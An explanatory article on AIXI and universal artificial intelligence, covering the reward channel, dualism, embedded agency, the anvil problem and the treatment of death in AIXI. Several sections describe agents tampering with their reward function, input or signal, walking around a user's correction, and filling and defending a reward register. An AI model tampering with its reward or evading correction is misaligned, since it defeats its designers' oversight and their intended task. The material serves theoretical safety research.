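# Embodied agents and the location of reward in universal artificial intelligence

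## The universal agent AIXI and its reward signal

Universal artificial intelligence, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would learn and act in a world it initially knows nothing about. Its central object is AIXI, an agent that receives a numerical reward from its surroundings and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. They build it from sequential decision theory, Bayesian inference and algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the programs that can produce it. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful because Hutter defined it completely, so a question about what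 a perfect reward maximiser would do has, at least in principle, a provable answer.

In this theory the reward comes from outside the agent. In a physical machine, however, the sensors, the memory and the device that produces the reward are all parts of the world that the machine's actions can change. A capable machine might therefore raise its reward by altering that device instead of doing its task. Whether it would gain by doing so depends on how one models the agent, the world and the reward.

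### The cycle of action, observation and reward

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it acts to maximise a cumulative reward. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Each reward is a single number, and rewards can be very sparse. A chess player, for example, might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

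*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) justifies the use of a reward by ruling out two other ways to give an agent a goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require an agent that understands language, and explanation has little effect even on a dog. The paper instead adds a separate channel that carries only a measure of how good the agent's current situation is. Animal trainers use treats in much the same way. The animal's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always wants more treats, but flexible in the broad sense that the trainer decides which trick earns one.

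Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of 1 is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round, while 0 or 2 earns 25 cents. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the heads will notice and switch. Nobody has to tell the player the aim of the game, because the payouts determine it. Legg and Hutter conclude that the environment implicitly defines the goal by fixing when rewards occur, so a full description of the environment is also a full description of the task. This is convenient for a general theory, but it also leads to much of the later trouble.

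The reward also breaks the symmetry that would otherwise exist between agent and environment, where each side's output is the other's input. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The reward channel lets humans control the agent, but only as long as they decide what goes through it.

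### The AIXI equation

Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. Let $a_i$ be the action in cycle $i$ and $e_i$ the percept, which consists of an observation $o_i$ and a reward $r_i$, and let $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ be the full lists over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

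The formula is easiest to read from the right. $q$ stands for a program and $U$ for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given a program and a list of actions, $U$ prints a list of observations and rewards. Each program is therefore a complete candidate for the environment, since it determines what the agent would observe and receive as reward for any actions it took. The last sum covers only programs whose output matches the percepts in question, including all those AIXI has already received. AIXI learns by permanently excluding programs that would have printed something different at any earlier cycle.

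Each remaining program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on sequence prediction in the 1960s. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. The programs are deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

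The square bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle to the last. To its left, maximising and averaging alternate because AIXI alternates between acting and receiving percepts. AIXI picks an action, averages over the percepts that could follow, picks the best next action for each of those percepts, and so on to the end of its life. A chess program searches through moves and replies in a similar way, but it assumes the worst reply where AIXI takes a weighted average. The "arg max" at the front means the formula returns the best first action, not its value.

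For example, suppose experience has eliminated all but two programs, and the agent can pull lever A or lever B.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the total weight | Reward for lever A | Reward for lever B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| $q_2$ | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

With one cycle left to live, lever A has an expected reward of 1, since both programs predict a reward of 1 for it. Lever B has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so AIXI pulls A. (The formula uses the raw weights rather than the shares, but dividing by the total does not change which action has the highest expected reward.) If $q_2$ were one bit shorter, its weight would rise to 1/16 and its share to one third. Lever B would then have an expected reward of 4/3, and AIXI would pull B, even though it had observed nothing new.

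With two cycles left and the original lengths, the choice changes again, and AIXI pulls lever B. Lever A yields 1, but the agent learns nothing from it and would pull A again, for a total of 2. Lever B reveals which program is the true one. If it yields 0, the agent switches to A and ends with 1. If it yields 4, the agent pulls B again and ends with 8. The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so AIXI's curiosity here is a by-product of maximising reward. Every plan fixed in advance has a lower expected total: 2 for pulling A twice, 1.6 for pulling B twice, and 1.8 for pulling each once in either order. Pulling B first is better only because the agent can choose its second pull after seeing the first reward, which the alternation in the formula expresses.

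The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, that is, on the choice of $U$. A poor choice can make the prior what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls "dogmatic", meaning heavily committed to particular hypotheses from the start. The theory has only a few such free choices, but they can greatly affect what the agent does.

AIXI is limit-computable, which means a computer could approximate its choice ever more closely but could never confirm that the current answer is final. Researchers have therefore built simplified versions. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play TicTacToe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

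### Where the reward enters

In the equation, the percept $e_k$ contains the observation $o_k$ and the reward $r_k$, and the program $q$ prints both. AIXI predicts its next reward the same way it predicts its next camera image, by running the programs that fit its experience so far. It has no other information about what the reward is for, and no term in the formula represents the task the reward's designer had in mind.

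Program $q_2$ might describe a workshop in which lever B starts a difficult job that the owner values at 4, or one in which lever B jolts the cable that carries the reward, so that the meter at the other end reads 4. If the two workshops produce the same percepts in response to the same actions, they enter the formula in the same way, except perhaps for program length, and AIXI pulls the lever in both for the same reason. The owner would care very much about the difference, but by Legg and Hutter's definition jolting the cable is not a mistake, because the environment defines the goal and rewards the jolt.

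### The dualistic assumption

In Hutter's construction, the agent and the environment are Turing machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Only two one-way tapes connect them, one for actions and one for percepts. The environment can therefore give the agent any input but cannot alter the agent itself.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI's actions adapt to what it perceives, but its policy (the rule that turns a history into an action) is fixed, and no event in the environment can overwrite it. They mention a common comparison between a dualistic agent and a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. The equation makes this dualistic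 assumption by treating the actions as free inputs to $U$. A candidate program can describe a world in which a rock falls on the agent's computer and the rewards stop, but not one in which the rock changes how the agent chooses.

The separation has a counterpart in computability. AIXI considers only environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, but a computer cannot approximate AIXI itself in this way. If the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore outside the set of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that guarantees no longer apply if they assume the true environment is in that set.

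Under dualism, the environment cannot change the agent's program, but it produces the agent's percepts, which include the reward. An agent that cannot represent changes to its own program can therefore still represent, and plan for, changes to the source of its reward.

Embodied and embedded agents fit the dualistic picture less well. An embodied agent has a physical body, with sensors, actuators, an energy supply and parts that can fail. An embedded agent's computation is carried out by the world it acts on, so the world can read or change that computation. Every real robot is both embodied and embedded, but a model can include a robot's body and still assume that the world cannot alter its program.

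An embodied agent's reward can also come from more than one source. External reward comes from outside the agent's body, for example from a teacher who presses a button. Internal reward is computed inside the agent's own system, for example from its battery level or its beliefs about the world. Hutter's imagined humanoid robot with an AIXI brain combines the two. The AIXI equation doesn't distinguish between them, because either kind of reward enters it as the number $r_k$.

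### Specification gaming and reward tampering

When an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, the fault can lie in several places. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term "reward process" for the machinery between the world and the reward. It typically includes a reward function (in practice a computer program that turns information about the world into a number) and a mechanism that collects the information. It may also include a way for the user to update the function. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually gets.

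The running example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, so the reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. If the designer mistakenly programs the reward to count rocks instead, an agent that fills the goal area with rocks will earn a high reward, even though every component works as built. This is specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without altering the function, its input or its signal.

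Reward tampering means changing the process that determines reward. In one version of the grid, two floor tiles hold the settings that decide whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent, and stepping on a tile flips its setting. The reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and visiting a tile that represents the user corrects it. An ordinary reward maximiser with enough skill will tamper with the reward function by flipping the settings until rocks and diamonds both count in its favour, and then collect both. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, walking around the user to avoid the correction is also tampering, because the designer was relying on that correction.

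In a second version, the agent cannot change the reward function but can tamper with its input. Certain tiles add a fake diamond to the agent's field of view, and the diamond stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme case is the delusion box, a thought experiment in which an agent chooses all of its own sensor readings.

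An agent can also leave the reward function and its input intact and overwrite the output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. Everitt and colleagues classify attacks on the reward program's output as function tampering. Treating them separately, as tampering with the reward signal, is useful when asking where the reward is located, because a sound function with accurate input gives no protection if the agent can write to the place where the reward is received.

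The line between gaming and reward tampering is less firm than the definitions suggest. Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming in which false input fools the reward function. They also point out that a standard model of states, actions and rewards is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. If the two tiles are treated as ordinary switches on the floor, the same behaviour is simply good play. Someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designer was relying on, and nobody has done this for AIXI.

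The terminology in the literature is also unsettled. Everitt and colleagues trace "reward hacking" to a 2016 paper by Amodei and co-authors, where it covers unintended reward from any cause, including both gaming and tampering. Most authors use "wireheading" more narrowly, but some apply it to attacks on the reward program and others to nearly any shortcut to reward. In its strict sense, wireheading is reward tampering in which an agent raises its own reward signal instead of achieving what the reward was meant to measure. When an author reports reward hacking or wireheading, it is worth checking which part of the reward process the agent touched, if any.

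### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), and in others set in the same universe, a wirehead is a person with an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centres. The stories refer to real experiments on rats, which began with Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

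The discovery was partly luck. James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. The experimenters then built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and it worked hard and persistently to do so. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a later review, recounts that they never established for certain where the tip of that first electrode lay, though X-rays suggested it was in or near the septal area.

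In the follow-up experiments that Olds (1958) describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a rat in a box with a pedal that did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident while looking out of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a shock to a rewarding site in the brain, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and it reached 7,000 at the most effective sites. To rule out a compulsion caused by the cramped box, the experimenters had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for the current. By the end of the test, both groups ran equally fast. In another test, well-fed rats crossed a painful electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

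The parallel with reward tampering is close. The current produced the effect of a reward without the food or mate that normally comes with it, much as an agent that overwrites its score gets points without playing the game. One large difference is that the experimenters installed the wire and the pedal, so the rats only had to discover what the pedal did. A machine that tampers with its own reward would usually have to find the means itself, and perhaps build them.

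Popular retellings also make the effect more uniform than it was. Everitt and colleagues repeat the familiar account in which the rats forgot to eat and sleep. In Olds's published records, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward, in the telencephalon, slowed down markedly in long sessions. One pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a whole day.

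## Theory of embodiment: what changes when the agent is part of its world

A rat's brain is part of the same physical world as the electrode inside it, so a current from outside can change what the rat does next. This cannot happen to AIXI, because the theory assumes that the environment cannot change AIXI's program. A machine built on the same principles would run on an ordinary computer, with memory that can fail and a power cable that someone can pull out. The theory would then describe the machine wrongly, including which parts of its own hardware it would protect, interfere with or ignore.

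### An agent inside the world it acts on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the general problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and so are her decisions. AIXI is a good model of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good model of Emmy and say that nobody has one.

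Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. These differences overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and it is then unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

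The dualistic picture has the advantage of making choice easy to define. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can ask what each button would do and press the best one. Emmy will take only one action, and her world already contains whatever causes her to take it. To compare her options, she has to reason about actions that her world will not produce. Any repair to AIXI that puts the agent inside the world therefore needs a new account of choice.

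### Hypotheses that leave out the agent

Because AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers, it cannot be one of them. When the truth is missing from its hypotheses, a Bayesian learner can grow surer of a wrong model as it sees more data. Suppose the learner assumes that a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, but the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. The learner will settle on a chance of one half, although every toss is perfectly predictable.

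Similarly, an AIXI that looked in a mirror could find programs that predict most of what the box in the mirror does, but none that matches the box exactly.

Making the agent computable does not solve this problem. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Since there are about $2^l$ such programs, AIXItl itself needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. Even with $l$ at only 20 bits, that is about a million times the limit $t$, so AIXItl is too slow to be one of the programs it considers. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that an agent smaller than its world cannot store even one complete and correct hypothesis about that world, let alone a large collection of them.

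### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI have long asked whether a robot that ran it would drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. They worry because the AIXI equation maximises over every action up to the last cycle, so AIXI evaluates each plan as if it will still be there, calculating perfectly, after the anvil has landed.

AIXI can still predict that the rewards would stop, but it cannot infer this, as an engineer would, from the fact that the chip under the anvil computes its choices. A candidate program might simulate the whole robot, including the motors, the cables and the chip. The program has to insert AIXI's chosen action somewhere, perhaps at the cable that leaves the chip. If the anvil cuts the cable, the simulated robot stops, as the real one would. If the anvil crushes only the chip, the program keeps feeding chosen actions into the cable, and the simulated robot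 keeps moving.

An embodied AIXI can therefore have a reason to interfere with the wire that carries its reward, but no comparable reason to protect the memory in which its reasoning runs.

Defenders of AIXI reply that many people have believed their minds to be separate from their bodies without dropping anvils on their heads. But people also feel pain, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. Pain is much like a reward produced inside the body, and it discourages damage long before anyone understands the effects. Designers could give an AIXI robot something similar by wiring damage sensors to its reward channel. That may keep the robot safe, but it adds to the reward without correcting what the agent believes about itself.

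A more ambitious remedy lets AIXI learn about its hardware from harmless tampering. Suppose engineers sometimes disturb the chip so that the robot's arm moves left when the AIXI calculation says right. If the agent records "left" as its action, the event looks like an ordinary choice and teaches it nothing about the chip. If it instead recalculates what it would have chosen, it gets "right", while its camera shows the arm going left. The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that certain physical disturbances to the chip change how the arm moves. The agent would then see an anvil falling on the chip as a permanent disturbance.

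If the interference follows a computable rule, the recalculating agent provably earns the same expected reward as an ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules explicitly included the interference. The proof assumes that the recalculation is exact, though, and a real machine could only approximate it. Nobody has shown how such a machine would treat its own past mistakes, or whether it would value a faster processor. The agent also has to experience some interference before it can learn about it.

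### When other agents can read the code

A body also exposes the agent's program to others. In one example, a robot, Rob, can trade with another agent, Omega, on a small grid. Rob carries goods worth \$1 and Omega carries goods worth \$100. Omega will trade only if it can check beforehand that Rob is bound to complete the swap. It cannot simulate Rob's whole program, so it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory, which must contain a short routine that drops the goods and then waits. A simple hand-written program can win this game. Rob never wins if it runs AIXItl, however many times it plays, because AIXItl controls only the register that holds the next move and cannot replace itself in the register that holds the program.

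A second game replaces the inspection with a thermometer. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate. Rob can take 3 points and leave Omega with nothing, but only after a long calculation that heats Rob's processor. Omega defects whenever it detects heat, and then both get 1 point. Rob would do best to think less and accept the 2 points. AIXItl works through its enormous list of programs in every cycle, so it always runs hot and gets 1 point.

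One reply is to connect AIXItl's output to its own program register. It could then rewrite itself, but after the first rewrite it might no longer be AIXItl, in which case the theorems about AIXItl would not apply. Another reply is to run AIXItl inside a wrapper that treats each output as a temporary program, executes it, and then restores AIXItl from a backup. This would let Rob pass the inspection and keep the agent intact, as long as nothing in the world damages the backup. In the second game, Rob could also run hot all the time while usually cooperating, so that Omega could infer nothing from its temperature.

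Losing a particular game proves little by itself. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that once an environment contains the agent's code, one can define, for any agent, an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. The trading game is fairer, because Omega will trade with any program that passes the check. AIXItl can lose this game and still be intelligent, but its loss shows that the claim that it outperforms every other agent within the same limits on time and length depends on nobody being able to read or change its program.

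### Death as missing probability

The mathematics of AIXI contains something that resembles death. Some candidate programs print percepts for a while and then compute forever without printing another. When such programs have positive weight, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1, forming an incomplete distribution called a semimeasure. The theory cannot simply exclude such programs, because no general procedure can tell which ones will stop printing.

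Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. If $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the next action and $\nu$ the environment, the chance of death in the next cycle is

$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where the sum covers every possible percept $e$. If the only possible percepts have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.1. The interpretation fits the formalism well, because the agent's policy turns a history that ends in a percept into an action. Without a new percept, there is no next action.

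A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it always receives the same percept and the same reward. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, missing probability is equivalent to entering a death state with a reward of 0. The expected total multiplies each reward by its probability, so percepts that never arrive add nothing to it, and neither do rewards of 0. AIXI therefore values death at 0, although no designer chose that number.

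Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on what else is available. Suppose a robot has three cycles left and three options. Safe work gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle. Risky work gives 0.9 per cycle, but in each cycle the robot has an even chance of dying before it receives the reward. Walking off a cliff kills it at once. The expected total for risky work is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.79. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

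| Option | Rewards in [0, 1] | Rewards in [−1, 0], death as missing probability | Rewards in [−1, 0], death as a state that pays −1 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe work | 1.80 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Risky work | 0.79 | −0.09 | −2.21 |
| Cliff | 0 | 0 | −3.00 |

The robot prefers safe work in the first column and the cliff in the second. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally makes no difference, because it lowers every option equally. Here it lowers only the rewards the robot receives while alive, and the value of death stays at 0. In the last column, death has an explicit reward that shifts with the others, so the robot prefers safe work again.

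Martin and colleagues prove both halves of this reversal for an agent that already knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, the agent avoids any action that means certain death, provided some other action has a value above 0. With strictly negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever one is available. If a reward of exactly 0 is possible, a life of constant zeros ties with death. They tentatively suggest that designers might use the effect as a safeguard, by building an agent that shuts itself down once it becomes capable enough to find a way. They acknowledge that an agent looking for a way to destroy itself would itself be dangerous.

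An agent that has to learn about its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two environments that produce the same percepts, one with a 10% risk of death in every cycle and the other safe. Each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment by 0.9 relative to the safe one. After 10 cycles the risky environment has 26% of the combined weight, and after 50 cycles about half a percent. If the environment is the risky one, the danger is still 10% per cycle, but the only evidence that could correct AIXI is its own death, which it cannot learn from. Martin and colleagues prove that in the long run AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually follows, whatever the real risk.

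AIXI can, however, go on believing in dangers that it avoids. If the only deadly action is jumping off a cliff and AIXI never jumps, it never gathers the misleading evidence of having survived, so it still believes that the cliff might be deadly. The same applies to the anvil. An AIXI that initially gave enough weight to programs that stop producing output after the anvil lands would leave the anvil alone, and nothing it later experienced would change that. The theory allows for this but does not guarantee it, because the initial weight depends on the length of the programs, not on anything about the chip.

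Missing probability can also be read as total ignorance about what comes next. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) argues that this reading is just as natural as the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utilities with Choquet integrals, which average outcomes when probabilities are incomplete. A cautious version assigns the missing probability to the worst possible outcome. In the example above, with rewards in [−1, 0], this rule would give a reward of −1 for each missing cycle and reproduce the last column, so the robot would no longer choose the cliff. They show that Choquet integrals recover AIXI's usual way of valuing the future as a special case, but cannot express every utility that the death interpretation allows. Choosing between the two readings is therefore a decision about the agent's goals, and that decision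 is implicit in the AIXI equation.

### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring go further and remove the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can rewrite them, but a separate computer with unlimited computing power still runs the code. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. In the second stage, which they call space-time embedding, the environment runs the agent too, in place of the separate computer. The agent is now a set of bits in the world, and the world's ordinary laws determine how those bits change.

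Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's bits at time $t$, with $\pi_1$ its initial program. The value of a history of such states is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

and the best agent is the initial program of at most $l$ bits that has the highest value $V(\pi_1)$. The term $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier states into $\pi_t$, $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much time $t$ counts. Separate actions, observations and rewards have all disappeared. So has the alternation of maximising and averaging in the AIXI equation, because the only maximisation left is the choice of the initial program, which takes place before the agent starts to run.

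The utility is thus a function of the sequence of states that the agent's bits pass through, and whoever sets up the problem chooses it. Orseau and Ring stress that the best program need not contain any representation of this function. Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Part of the agent is a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose a program's value is its expected average utility over the next three steps. A passive program with a 20% chance of losing its heart at each step has a value of about 0.65, while a program that dodges gliders and has a 5% chance has a value of about 0.90. The dodging program is better, even if nothing in its code refers to a heart.

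This changes what an agent can gain by tampering. If the utility depends on the state of the world, an agent cannot raise it by altering a number stored in its own memory. The equation permits such a utility, for example the number of live cells on the entire grid, because $\pi_t$ can stand for the whole grid after the first step. But if the designers define the utility as the reading of a reward register inside the agent, the best initial program is one that fills the register and defends it. Embedding the agent forces the designers to specify which bits they care about, but does not decide between these two kinds of utility.

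The equation needs $\rho$, a description of the universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that people have very little insight into it. The equation selects the best program but doesn't specify how that program would reason, or where the agent ends once its bits have mixed with the rest of the grid. In their study of embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that anyone can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

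It is also hard to specify how the agent should reason. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that use formal logic to decide whether to rewrite themselves. With some simple designs, an agent can put off an important task forever, because at every step it can prove that a later version of itself will do the task. Other designs avoid this error but cannot justify even a plainly safe rewrite. This second problem comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that relies on such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same system will reason correctly.

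### Predicting actions and percepts together

A smaller fix keeps AIXI's structure and lets the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Demski and Garrabrant show why this is risky with a choice between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. An agent that is certain it will take the \$10 assigns a probability of 0 to taking the \$5, so it has to divide 0 by 0 to work out what it would expect after taking the \$5.

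An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the \$5 yields one amount and taking the \$10 yields a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement "taking the \$5 yields \$5, and taking the \$10 yields \$0". If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the \$5, making the first half of $P$ true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the \$10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, whenever it can prove such an implication for a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the \$5.

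Wyeth and Hutter study what happens when AIXI predicts its own actions with probabilities instead of proofs. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. That distribution gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability, so the division by zero never arises. But the agent's actions now count as evidence about the world. In ordinary AIXI, programs receive the actions as inputs, so predicting them doesn't increase a program's weight. Here, a program that gave each past action a probability of 0.9 gains weight over one that gave each a probability of 0.5. After ten actions, the ratio of their weights has grown by a factor of 357, even if both predicted the percepts equally well.

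This can interfere with learning in very simple environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider one that copies each action back as the next percept, so that action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule for any sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI fails to learn it for some sequences, and that the probability it assigns to the whole correct series of percepts shrinks towards zero.

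They also find that rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 removes the failure, and the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment. Without rescaling, then, the probability the agent withholds from the right percept goes to no percept at all, rather than to a wrong one. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation of this missing probability as the chance of death, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die in a perfectly safe world, whereas ordinary AIXI learns that the world is safe.

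The harmful action sequences in this result are uncomputable, and the proof chooses them specifically to defeat the agent. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. It is also unknown whether rescaling helps when the environment is random.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach based on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An AIXI with such an oracle belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include itself. A computer could also approximate this agent ever more closely over time. However, the approach assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear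 how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same idea. Its agents consider whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, and predict their own actions and percepts jointly. They can therefore treat their own decisions as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two identical copies can both cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. The paper proves that a preference for simple universes favours those with similar agents, since a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. This addresses the problem of copies that Demski and Garrabrant raised. The paper leaves open where the reward comes from, and an agent that understands its own place in the universe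 may be better at finding the device that produces its reward.

### The embedded automaton

The agents in these repairs are mostly unlimited in what they can compute. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start from the limits instead. Their environment is an unbounded grid of cells that all follow the same local rule and that together can run any program. The Game of Life is again an example, since each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite machine, or automaton, that occupies some of the cells. It has input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and internal cells $\Theta$, and two rules describe what it does:

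$$y = \pi(x;\theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x;\theta)$$

The input and the internal state determine the output in the first and the next internal state in the second. Here $u$ is an update rule, not a utility. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells include everything that can affect the internal cells, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent that sees only part of its environment. The usual separation of agent and environment is therefore a special case, and one can check whether its condition holds.

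The size of the internal state limits what the agent can do. An automaton with three internal cells that can each be on or off has eight possible states. If its input never changes, it cannot stay silent for eight steps and then signal on the ninth, because by the ninth step it must have returned to a state in which it was silent. A larger automaton could do this but would fail at some longer count. By the general theorem, capacity can never exceed the size of the internal state, so there are always behaviours the agent cannot produce. AIXI has no such limit, and Orseau and Ring directly restrict only the length of the initial program.

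The definition allows the input cells to carry a reward from outside but does not require it. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal, interactivity, that depends only on the agent's own inputs and outputs. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour from scratch, minus the length of the shortest program that produces it from a record of the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because both programs are short. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help predict its future and both programs are long. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable score depends on the agent's capacity.

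Nobody can calculate these program lengths exactly, so the paper uses prediction errors as a substitute. The agent's score is how much lower its errors are when it keeps learning than those of a copy that has stopped, so an agent that stops learning scores zero. In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, which gave it complete control over its input. Networks built only from linear layers kept up their scores by producing slowly changing waves, and larger linear networks did better. Standard nonlinear networks collapsed and produced no predictable pattern.

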